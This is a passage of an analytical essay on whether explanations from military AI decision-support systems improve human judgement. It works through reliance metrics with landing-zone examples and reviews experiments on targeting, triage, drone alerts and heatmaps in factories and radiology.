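The remaining systems are opaque and could make serious mistakes. If such a weapon operates without supervision, nobody can read an explanation during the mission. An explanation written in advance would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition the weapon might encounter, so it would be too long to use or incomplete.

An explanation could in principle help a person who supervises the weapon or shares in its decisions, but Wood sees several ways it could do harm. He cites Rudin's example of an image classifier whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same on one photograph of a dog. A short explanation can omit the factor behind an error, and a full one takes too long to read in combat. Even a good explanation might persuade an army that anyone with general training in AI can operate any such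 system. Wood also worries that explainability will become a formality and reduce the pressure to train people properly with the system they will use.

Wood would instead give each system, or small group of linked systems, a dedicated handler who trains with it from early on. His model is the combat dog. A handler cannot read the dog's mind, but after long training together can tell when it is likely to misbehave, and will predict its actions better than an animal psychologist who knows more about why dogs behave as they do. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, and doubts that a detailed written guide to them would help a stranger much. On this view, safe use depends on being able to predict the system, which people learn through familiarity, and explanations are mainly for design and for finding out what went wrong afterwards.

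### When a person has to judge advice

Predictability is a better standard for weapons, which are Wood's main examples, than for advice. A weapon's handler needs to know what it will do next. A commander looking at a recommended landing zone already knows what the system has done, and needs to know whether it is right. If she knows only that the system is right 80% of the time, she cannot tell which recommendations to reject. To do better than accepting them all, she needs information that separates the right recommendations from the wrong. Her own knowledge of the valley may be enough. An explanation could help her apply that knowledge by showing that the score depends on a road she knows is flooded.

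Familiarity also requires feedback. A dog handler watches the dog work hundreds of times and sees its mistakes, while a commander seldom finds out whether a zone she rejected was safe. Her experience can also go out of date overnight if a contractor updates the model, and when a platform has thousands of users, they cannot all get the months of practice that a handler gets.

Another argument concerns responsibility. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. It seems unfair to hold a commander responsible for accepting a bad recommendation if she had no grounds to reject it. Wood can answer that it is reasonable to hold handlers responsible for their dogs, even though nobody can read a dog's reasons. The comparison is weaker for advice, because a handler can see much of the situation he sends the dog into,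 while a target recommendation may be based on thousands of records the commander has never seen.

These arguments support giving the commander something to check, but it need not be a heatmap or a decision tree. When the landing-zone recommendation depended on a ten-day-old patrol report, the date of the sighting would have helped her more than either. The arguments also don't address Wood's main practical worry, that explanations can make people too confident. Only an experiment can show whether they do.

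### What would settle the dispute

One suitable experiment would compare two groups of people who had trained with the system for months and two groups with only general training in AI. One group of each kind would see explanations. If Wood is right, explanations would do little to improve the experienced users' decisions and could lead the others to accept more wrong advice. If explanations work as their supporters hope, both groups that see them would reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice.

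The researchers could then move everyone to a similar system with different faults. Wood expects explanations to make such a move seem easier than it is. If so, people who had seen explanations should be more confident after the move than those who had not, but no more accurate.

Supporters of explanations could not count praise from users as proof, because Wood worries that users will like explanations that mislead them. If explanations helped experienced users make better decisions under combat time limits, Wood would have to count that as evidence against him, even if the explanations helped engineers more. An improvement among students with unlimited time would not refute him.

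Explanations meant for accountability require different evidence. An investigator should be able to reconstruct from the saved record what the commander saw and which inputs led to the recommendation. Researchers could test this by giving investigators records of past decisions, some with explanations and some without, and counting how many causes they identify correctly. An explanation might pass that test without helping the commander make a better decision.

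### What to measure

Trust questionnaires are the easiest measure to collect. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) used three parts of an established questionnaire on trust in automation. The 57 participants, all with some experience of AI or machine learning, checked alerts about cyberattacks on drones, working with no explanation, a dashboard of explanations, or a chatbot that answered questions about the alert. The researchers also recorded participants' decisions before and after they used the display.

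The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the advice. Agreement doesn't distinguish good advice from bad, so researchers should report separately how often people accept each. Decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, depends on both rates and on the quality of the system.

Time matters because explanations take time to read. If a heatmap adds 20 seconds to each of 100 recommendations, it takes up 33 minutes that the staff could have spent checking the oldest reports. A faster decision could mean either that the user understood the explanation quickly or that they stopped thinking once it appeared.

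### How a higher acceptance rate can help or harm

Suppose a system recommends 100 landing zones, one at a time, and commanders accept or reject each. They are right when they accept a safe zone or reject an unsafe one. Without an explanation, they accept 75% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy is

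Decision accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is the share of recommendations that are right, a is the share of right recommendations they accept, and b is the share of wrong recommendations they accept.

| System's accuracy | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 72% | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 78% |
| Right 50% of the time | 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 67.5% | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 60% |

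The explanation has the same effect on the commanders in both rows, but it improves their decisions with the better system and worsens them with the poorer one. It breaks even when

p = rise in b / (rise in a + rise in b) = 30 / (15 + 30) = 2/3

So if the system is right less than two-thirds of the time, this explanation does harm. A headquarters could test the explanation at a training ground where the system is right 80% of the time and find a gain of 6 percentage points, then move to a theatre where the system is right half the time and lose 7.5 points.

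The explanation also makes the commanders worse at telling good advice from bad, even where accuracy rises. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 35 percentage points to 20. Gaps can narrow simply because people accept more of everything, so psychologists often use a measure that allows for this, called d′:

d′ = z(a) − z(b)

Here z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. The value falls from about 0.93 to 0.76, which confirms that the commanders are worse at telling right advice from wrong. They are more accurate with the better system only because most of the extra advice they accept happens to be right.

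Anyone who accepted every recommendation from that system would be right 80% of the time, compared with 78% with an explanation. Whether accepting every recommendation is a good policy depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

| Policy, for 100 recommendations of which 80 are right | Safe zones rejected | Unsafe zones accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide without explanation | 20 | 8 | 72% |
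| Decide with explanation | 8 | 14 | 78% |
| Accept everything | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| Reject everything | 80 | 0 | 20% |

Rejecting a safe zone may delay a mission by an hour, while accepting an unsafe one may kill a crew. If an unsafe acceptance is k times as harmful as a safe rejection, the total harm is 20 + 8k without the explanation and 8 + 14k with it. Accepting everything does the least harm when k is below about 1.3, and using the explanation does the least when k is between 1.3 and 2. From 2 to 7.5, the commanders do better without the explanation. Above 7.5, they should stop using this system for the decision, because even their unaided judgement lets too many unsafe zones through. Few officers would consider losing a crew less than twice as bad as a delay, so an explanation that raised accuracy by six points could still fail for landing zones. It might pass for supply schedules, where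 the two kinds of mistake are about equally harmful.

### Correcting and keeping first judgments

Acceptance rates do not show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. A planner may accept a landing zone because the system persuaded her or because she had already chosen it. The two appropriate-reliance ratios separate these cases, but they require her to record a judgment before she sees the advice:

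- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first judgments corrected after right advice / all wrong first judgments that met right advice
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first judgments kept despite wrong advice / all right first judgments that met wrong advice

Suppose the planners judge the 100 zones themselves beforehand, along with some zones that the system rejects, so that they cannot guess its answer. On the 100 recommended zones, they are right 60% of the time, whether or not the system is right. They also never abandon a judgment that the system shares. The acceptance rates from the previous example then give these results:

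| Recommendation and first judgment | Cases | Accepted without explanation | Accepted with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice, right first judgment | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Right advice, wrong first judgment | 32 | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong advice, right first judgment | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong advice, wrong first judgment | 8 | 8 | 8 |

RAIR rises from 37.5% (12/32) to 75% (24/32). RSR falls from 100% to 50%, because the explanation leads the planners to abandon half of the correct judgments that the system contradicted. An explanation that supported calibrated reliance would raise at least one ratio without lowering the other. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar conflict in their drone study, where both kinds of explanation raised accuracy but made people less likely to keep a correct first judgment when the advice was wrong.

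The ratios use only cases of disagreement. In the landing-zone example, they exclude 56 of the 100 cases, and RSR depends on 12. In the drone study, the system was wrong on six of 20 alerts. A participant who first judged three of those six correctly could only have an RSR of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and one who judged none of them correctly would have no RSR. Researchers should therefore report the number of cases used in each ratio.

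Recording a first judgment also changes the task, because people who have committed to an answer may examine the advice more critically than a commander who sees the recommendation first, as commanders usually do in operations. Comparing them with a second group that gives only a final decision would show how much difference this makes.

### Designing the experiment

Researchers must include wrong advice in the test. If every recommendation in the landing-zone experiment had been right, the rise in acceptance from 75% to 90% would have looked like a pure gain. The errors should also resemble the system's real ones. Randomly changing some answers would not test whether commanders notice a stale threat report. The share of wrong advice matters too, because people may check less carefully when errors are rare. Nguyen and colleagues chose their alerts by hand, so the system was right on 70% of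 them, compared with 81% in their technical tests. If researchers report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, readers can recalculate the accuracy for another error rate, as long as people would behave the same way at that rate.

A study that includes few wrong recommendations can easily miss harm. By a standard calculation, researchers need about 42 independent decisions on wrong advice in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 40% to 70%. If the system is right 80% of the time, each group must make about 210 decisions in total to include that many on wrong advice. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take nearly 390 decisions on wrong advice per group. Repeated decisions by the same person are not independent, so studies that use them need even more.

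One comparison group should receive the same recommendations without explanations. Another should also see a confidence score, the system's estimate of the chance that its recommendation is right, which is much easier to display and quicker to read than an explanation. Suppose the system gives 60 of its 100 recommendations a confidence of 95%, and 57 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 57.5%, and 23 are right. A staff that accepts the 60 at once and checks the 40 by a method that is right nine times out of ten will make 57 + 36 = 93 correct decisions. A staff given explanations would have to make more than 93 correct decisions with the same time and the same access to records. The drone study could not make this comparison, because the researchers included wrong answers with high confidence scores and correct answers with low ones to prevent participants from relying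 on confidence alone.

A further check would be to show one group a false heatmap, taken at random from another case. If it raises acceptance as much as the real heatmap does, people are responding to the presence of colours and not to information about the model.

The participants should be the people who will use the explanation, with the training they will have in the field. An analyst who checks vehicle labels every day may spot a strange heatmap that a commander would accept, so a result for one does not apply to the other. Nguyen and colleagues required participants to have experience of AI, which many staff officers lack, and had them audit alerts after the event. If a commander will have one minute to decide, the test should have a one-minute limit that includes the time to open and read the explanation.

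The headquarters should also set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. For an explanation to be worth adding, the gain from right advice must outweigh the cost of wrong advice:

p × (rise in a) > k × (1 − p) × (rise in b)

For the landing-zone system that is right 80% of the time, the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.06k. An officer who decides in advance that losing a helicopter is at least 50 times as bad as a delay would reject the explanation, even if its users liked it very much.

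## Experiments on military tasks

An explanation should help people reject wrong advice as well as accept right advice, but few experiments on military tasks have tested both. The largest experiment recorded whether military personnel approved strikes, but its published summaries do not report whether those strikes should have been approved. A study of medical triage measured only trust. Two studies examined how officer cadets respond to AI advice, but the advice had no explanations. A study of cyberattacks on drones included both explanations and some wrong advice, so it comes closest to the evidence a headquarters needs.

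### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting, then tested how it affected decisions about strikes. According to the project's University of Haifa web page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants would assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because it is unclear who is responsible for a machine's mistakes.

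Shereshevsky (2026), one of the three researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers call this reluctance to act on a machine's advice algorithmic aversion. They found no evidence of automation bias.

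According to the abstract, adding "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations of the AI's recommendations. These features were probably pieces of source data. The security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced the abstract on his blog (Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*), where a commenter who had looked at the paper described its figures. The commenter wrote that participants in the second study saw strike scenarios with three points of source data, while those in the first saw scenarios without them. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it fits Shereshevsky's description of the addition as "more detailed information".

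If the comment is accurate, the experiments tested neither heatmaps nor decision trees. For the landing zone, the equivalent explanation would show the planner the patrol report and its date, without attributions for slope, nearness and clearance. The result would support letting officers trace a recommendation to its sources, but would provide little evidence on whether colours on a map help them.

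The comment also suggests that the researchers did not randomly assign who saw an explanation. Each experiment compared AI with human analysts, and only the second included source data. Estimating the effect of the source data therefore requires comparing the two experiments, which may have differed in their participants, dates or scenarios. In a country at war, people's willingness to approve a strike could change within a few months.

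Shereshevsky reports that the extra detail eliminated the gap between AI and human analysts, but this could have happened in more than one way. Suppose people in the first experiment approved 60% of strikes based on human intelligence and 50% of those based on AI. If both figures were 60% in the second experiment, the source data made people more willing to accept the AI's advice. If both were 50%, the data made them more cautious about human intelligence and didn't change their view of AI. Which result is preferable depends on whether one wants more scrutiny, as a commander might, or wider use of the software, as a vendor might.

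Approval measures reliance, and neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay reports accuracy or mentions deliberately wrong advice, so the aversion to AI could have been good judgement or a mistake. The comparison with human analysts also can't show whether people defer too much to both. If participants approved 80% of strikes based on wrong human intelligence and 70% of those based on wrong AI intelligence, they would be averse to AI by the researchers' definition, yet they would still accept most of its errors. The finding of no automation bias therefore means only that people did not defer to AI more than to human analysts.

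The same commenter lists being male, holding conservative politics and feeling vengeful towards the adversary among the traits associated with higher approval. If that is right, approval rates for the same display could vary with who is on duty. Shereshevsky himself calls the work "a single study with clear limitations" and urges caution.

### Approvals in about 20 seconds

Press reports describe much quicker acceptance of AI suggestions. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, in which six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system that reportedly identified as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war in Gaza. One officer spent about 20 seconds checking a proposed target and felt he added only "a stamp of approval". Sources also said that an internal assessment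 found about one in ten identifications wrong, although no independent auditor confirmed that figure.

Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (+972 Magazine, 2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The Israeli military rejects this. It describes Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and says that a person's inclusion does not establish that they are a lawful target. It has also said that analysts must independently investigate suggestions from Habsora, a related system, and that an authorised officer must approve them. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports the military's more general statement that trained people make its targeting decisions.

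In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that the early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing a 2024 report, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders would accept. Both accounts could be true if commanders set a low threshold for suspicion and an officer then spent 20 seconds on each name that met it.

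Retellings have also applied the 20-second figure to more people. In *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, it comes from one officer, but another commenter on Schneier's blog quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* in which "many operators" approved suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

Testimony of this kind has an advantage over an experiment because it describes real decisions under a real workload. But six officers' accounts can't show how common a practice was. A short check also doesn't prove that an officer deferred to the AI, because an officer can reject a name in 20 seconds too. To measure calibrated reliance, an investigator would need a log of how long each check took, which names officers approved, and which identifications later proved wrong.

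An experiment can isolate the effect of one change, such as attributing intelligence to AI instead of a human analyst. But participants in a simulation know that nobody will die and that researchers are studying them. One commenter wondered whether being studied changed how they behaved. Participants also don't face the pressure of working through a long list. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

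The experiment and the testimony are compatible, because an officer may be wary of a single AI recommendation in a study and still approve hundreds during a busy shift. Rules set by superiors may also outweigh an officer's reluctance. The aversion in *Black Box Warfare* was strongest when collateral damage was high, but two of the officers in the press investigation alleged that early rules in Gaza allowed attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians alongside one junior militant.

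Wariness of AI also depends on knowing that AI produced the intelligence. In the experiments, the researchers told participants whether intelligence came from AI or human analysts, so participants could treat the two differently. Commanders who read unlabelled reports can't make that distinction. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how intelligence was derived, including whether it came from human analysts. A label would be easy to add and quick to read.

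A single line of explanation might also fit into a 20-second check, whereas spending three minutes on a full heatmap for each of 37,000 names would take 1,850 hours. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* cites a 2024 Human Rights Watch analysis that found military publications describing ways to link people to armed groups, including through shared chat groups or repeated changes of phone or address. The organisation cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs were not fully accessible. If a system scored people on such signs, an attribution reading "changed phone four times" would give an officer something to question, since people who flee their homes often change or borrow phones.

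A lower approval rate can still lead to more strikes if the system proposes more targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If officers approved 80% of the targets from the human process and only 60% of those from the AI, they would approve 80 strikes a year with the first and 10,950 with the second. Shereshevsky suggests, as theory and not as a finding, that armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or attack every lawful target. Removing that limit could greatly increase destruction even if officers remain sceptical of each recommendation.

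### Cadets and advice without explanations

The participants in *Black Box Warfare* were all military, so the experiments cannot show whether soldiers treat AI differently from other people. To find out, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants first identified a target themselves, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

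The researchers had two competing predictions about over-reliance. Cadets might rely on AI too much because officers expect to fight at speeds that encourage delegating to machines. Or they might rely on it less than the public, because West Point teaches every cadet about AI and they expect to use such systems when lives are at stake. The results favoured the second prediction, as the cadets were less prone to distorted judgements than the public. The researchers describe this as "better calibrated trust", although the study measured reliance rather than trust.

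Military training could plausibly explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public sample came from an earlier study, so the cadets may have had more experience of AI by the time they took part. All the cadets attended one American academy, while the public sample covered nine countries. Comparing people of similar age and education removes some of the other differences. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45% completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to do so.

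Cadets are also at the start of their careers. A commander who has worked with a system for two years has seen far more of its successes than someone completing a 12-minute survey, and that experience may make over-reliance more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer whose system has been right 99 times in a row may therefore check the next recommendation less closely than a cadet who knows the advice may be wrong.

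Distrust can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. An explanation that only made people more sceptical would not have prevented this, because the crew needed a reason to believe the system when it was right.

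An Australian experiment found that AI advice made no detectable difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each trainee acted as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In each clip, a stranger appeared carrying either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or phone. The trainees had to decide whether to shoot, and their orders allowed it only if they positively identified hostile intent.

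Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated the output of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The other clips had none. The researchers measured accuracy, meaning whether the trainee made the decision the rules required. Neither the presence of labels nor their correctness had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. What the stranger carried affected it much more in most of the tests.

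Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted what they saw for themselves. The researchers had also warned that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some trainees to ignore them. A longer report on the project, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly straightforward situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

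That confidence was not always justified. If the researchers used a standard logit model, which converts coefficients into probabilities, their results imply that in one scene filmed at higher resolution, trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle. When the stranger had a camera and the right decision was not to shoot, that figure fell to about 29%. Correct labels could therefore have improved many decisions, but the study found no significant benefit.

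The labels may have had an effect even though the experiment found no significant one. In the same scene, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the uncertainty was large enough that they could have raised a 50% chance of a right decision to about 60% or lowered it to about 40%. The labels, such as a box marked "camera", also gave advice without explaining it. An explanation might have persuaded the trainees to take the labels seriously, but it would have had to do so within a 20-second clip.

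None of these three groups of military participants simply deferred to AI. The Israeli personnel preferred human intelligence, the American cadets relied on AI more sensibly than civilians did, and the Australian trainees seem to have ignored it. But professional training does not always protect people from bad advice. In the helicopter experiment by Friesen and colleagues, a suggested route significantly worsened pilots' decisions. A pilot choosing a route, or a commander judging a landing zone, may not be able to check advice as directly as someone comparing a label with a video.

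### Trust in a triage system

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on explanations in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*. Their study was part of In the Moment, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that examines whether people are more willing to hand decisions to an AI that decides as they would. The task in the study was triage, deciding whom to treat when there are too many casualties to treat at once.

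The 263 participants were civilians with no medical or triage training, recruited from Reddit and Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They made choices in four written scenarios, then reviewed decisions by automated decision-makers in similar scenarios. Some decisions matched the participants' own choices, and others were the opposite. For each decision, 85 people could click a button to see an explanation, 81 saw the explanation by default, and 97 received none. All participants rated their trust on a five-point scale.

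The table gives the main results as odds ratios. A value above 1 means a higher trust rating was more likely, and a value below 1 means it was less likely.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|
| System made the same choice as the participant, rather than the opposite one | 1.87 | .02 |
| Explanation shown by default, rather than behind a button | 0.94 | .82 |
| No explanation, rather than one behind a button | 0.64 | .10 |
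| Additional effect of agreement when the explanation appeared by default | 1.05 | .89 |
| Additional effect of agreement when there was no explanation | 1.41 | .36 |

People trusted the system more when it agreed with them. Trust was almost the same whether the system showed the explanation by default or hid it behind a button. It was lower without an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant at the .05 level (p = .10).

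An odds ratio of 0.64 would matter if it were real. If half the ratings were "agree" or higher with an explanation behind a button, about 39% would be that high without one. But the uncertainty runs from an odds ratio of about 0.38, a large loss of trust when the explanation is removed, to 1.08, a slight gain. Smith and colleagues count the result as support for their hypothesis that explanations increase trust, though it is better treated as a reason to run a larger study.

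Their results do not support their other conclusion, that explanations had the greatest effect when the participant and the system already agreed. The additional effects in the last two rows are far from significant, and the estimates for having no explanation suggest the opposite. Lacking an explanation lowered the odds of a higher rating by 36% when the system disagreed with the participant, but by only about 10% when it agreed (0.64 × 1.41 ≈ 0.90).

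The more basic limitation is that the study measured only trust. Participants did not accept or reject any advice, and the programme deliberately concentrates on decisions in which experts disagree and no answer is clearly right. The study therefore could not show whether trust rose for good recommendations and fell for bad ones. Agreement with the participant is a poor substitute for correctness, since a system that copied each person's mistakes would have earned more trust than one that corrected them. For example, a planner who wrongly believes that the western valley is safe would trust a system that recommends landing there.

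Smith and colleagues chose untrained civilians to study trust in people without expertise. A combat medic's knowledge might make an explanation more useful, or might help the medic recognize that it was nonsense. The researchers recommend repeating the study under time pressure in military exercises or emergency drills, and following people over longer periods in which the AI makes errors.

### Explanations for drone alerts

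Unlike the triage study, the drone study by Nguyen and colleagues recorded reliance and accuracy as well as trust, and six of the system's 20 verdicts were wrong. Each of the three groups had 19 people.

The dashboard offered four kinds of explanation: SHAP attributions, counterfactuals showing what change would reverse the verdict, a tool for changing the features and seeing the result, and charts of how the likelihood of an attack generally changed as one feature varied. The chatbot drew on the same explanations, and the third group saw only the verdict.

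The dashboard combined four explanations, some instance-level and some model-level, none of which was a decision-tree surrogate. Combining them is realistic, but it means that nobody can tell which of the four helped.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong first judgements corrected after right advice (RAIR) | 35% | 50% | 48% |
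| Right first judgements kept despite wrong advice (RSR) | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, the dashboard by 12 percentage points and the chatbot by 9. This is the best evidence among these studies that explanations can help with a military task. However, anyone who accepted all of the AI's verdicts would have scored 70%. The dashboard group beat that by four points and the chatbot group by one, and with only 19 people in each group, either difference could be due to chance.

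If each decision was simply to accept or reject the verdict, how often each group accepted correct and wrong verdicts can also be roughly estimated from the averages. Those who saw only the verdict accepted about 76% of the correct verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones. The dashboard group accepted 93% and 70%, and the chatbot group 93% and 80%. By this calculation, the dashboard led people to accept more correct verdicts without accepting more wrong ones, as an explanation should. The chatbot led people to accept more of both, so it would be worth using only if accepting a wrong verdict were less than four times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

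The dashboard looks worse on RSR. Its users kept only 29% of their correct first judgements when the system contradicted them, compared with 57% among people who saw only the verdict. They should therefore have accepted more wrong advice overall, unless other users who had first agreed with a wrong verdict rejected it after reading the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

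Some of the published test statistics also look too large, possibly because the researchers treated repeated decisions by the same person as independent. Given the averages, the spread of scores and groups of 19, the statistic should be around 10 for RSR and about 1 for RAIR, but the paper reports 38 and 11. The statistic for accuracy is close to the expected value. With the smaller values, the fall in RSR would still be significant, but the rise in RAIR would not. The claim that explanations helped people correct their mistakes is therefore weaker than it appears, although the gain in accuracy stands.

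The study also shows the limits of trust questionnaires. Average trust was nearly the same for the dashboard (4.20) and the chatbot (4.23). The chatbot group rated their explanations as slightly more useful (4.10 against 3.90) and reported slightly better understanding (3.78 against 3.68), yet they kept fewer of their correct judgements and were slightly less accurate. With groups this small, the difference in RSR could be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that people made better decisions with the higher-rated explanations.

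Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's fluent answers made it easy to accept its conclusions without checking them. The dashboard presented the evidence less conveniently, which may have encouraged people to examine it. The experiment did not test this explanation, but the concern is reasonable for military systems that use language models to summarise intelligence. A commander may find a well-written paragraph easier to read than a chart, but the paragraph can make weak evidence look conclusive.

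The participants resembled neither commanders nor the West Point cadets. Cadets handled unexplained advice better than the public did, so officers might be less easily swayed by a chatbot. But officers without the participants' experience of AI might find SHAP attributions harder to question. Giving the same three displays to trained staff would test both possibilities.

To reduce over-reliance, Nguyen and colleagues propose that the display should sometimes make it harder to agree with the system. For example, when the system's confidence is low, users would have to compare its claim with a particular chart before confirming an action. The landing-zone display could similarly require the planner to open the patrol report before accepting the score of 90. The age of the threat report would be a better trigger there than low confidence, because the system's confidence in the zone is high even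 though the report is ten days old.

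## Experiments on other tasks with the same kinds of explanation

The experiments on military tasks provide little evidence about heatmaps over images or decision trees that people consult while they work. Researchers have tested both more directly in factories, hospitals and video games, and the results range from large gains to measurable harm.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, obtained some of the most favourable results for heatmaps. They tested professionals on tasks from their own jobs and compared heatmaps with unexplained advice, which few earlier studies had done.

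In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that marked where the suspected defect was. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. They received either a score alone or a score with a heatmap.

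| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

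Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faulty and sound cases, so the rare defects count as much as the common good boards.

With heatmaps, the factory workers accepted more right advice, rejected more wrong advice and took no longer. Almost three-quarters of them also outperformed the AI working alone. But the AI was rarely wrong. It missed two of the 28 defects, and its balanced accuracy of 95.6% implies three false alarms among the 172 boards without defects. The improvement in rejecting wrong advice therefore comes from only five images, which may not represent the errors a different recogniser would make.

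The radiologists improved mainly by accepting more of the AI's correct advice. With heatmaps, the share of the AI's errors they overruled fell from 57.7% to 50.8%. This drop is also uncertain, because the AI again made five errors, this time in 50 images. Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion that explanations made experts more likely to overrule wrong advice, but that was true only in the factory experiment.

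By the rule for weighing the two kinds of mistake, the radiologists' heatmap is worth having unless accepting wrong advice is more than about 13 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. That limit assumes an AI that is right 90% of the time, as this one was. If the AI were right only 60% of the time and the radiologists behaved the same way, the limit would fall to about two. But the heatmap did not cause the radiologists to miss more lesions, and their ability to tell right advice from wrong seems to have improved slightly, with d′ rising from about 0.79 to 0.94 when calculated from the average acceptance rates.

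Neither experiment shows that people used the heatmap to understand the model. Workers could see from the score that a board was suspect, and the heatmap also showed them where to look. A plain circle around the same spot, or a heatmap from an unrelated method that happened to find the defect, might have helped as much. The researchers had no comparison group that saw a circle or a false heatmap.

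### Where heatmaps did not help

Heatmaps have a much more mixed record in the wider literature, where image heatmaps are usually called saliency maps. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of them. Of the 47 that included a comparison without heatmaps, 26 reported a benefit, 33 no effect and 14 harm. These counts add up to more than 47 because one study can find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. The counts don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis.

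The results depended heavily on the task. Heatmaps were most consistently useful for finding faults in a model, such as a classifier's reliance on something irrelevant in the picture. They rarely helped people decide what a picture showed, which is an analyst's usual job. In one of the few studies with specialists, heatmaps did not make experts more accurate at classifying sonar images of mines. Medical experts usually gained nothing either, and in one study heatmaps led them to see disease in normal images. One kind of heatmap helped experienced chess players choose moves, while two others made their choices worse.

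This pattern suggests that heatmaps are more useful to an engineer or an officer testing a recogniser than to an analyst confirming its labels. Müller also reports that automated measures of a heatmap's quality, including its fidelity to the model, usually disagree with user studies. A heatmap that passes the fidelity tests may therefore not help its users.

Predicting what a model will do next is harder still. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people whether an image network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 new pictures. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar pictures and the network's results on them, and half the participants also saw heatmaps of those examples. Everyone earned a bonus for each correct prediction. Those with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time,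 compared with 55.1% for the others. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14.

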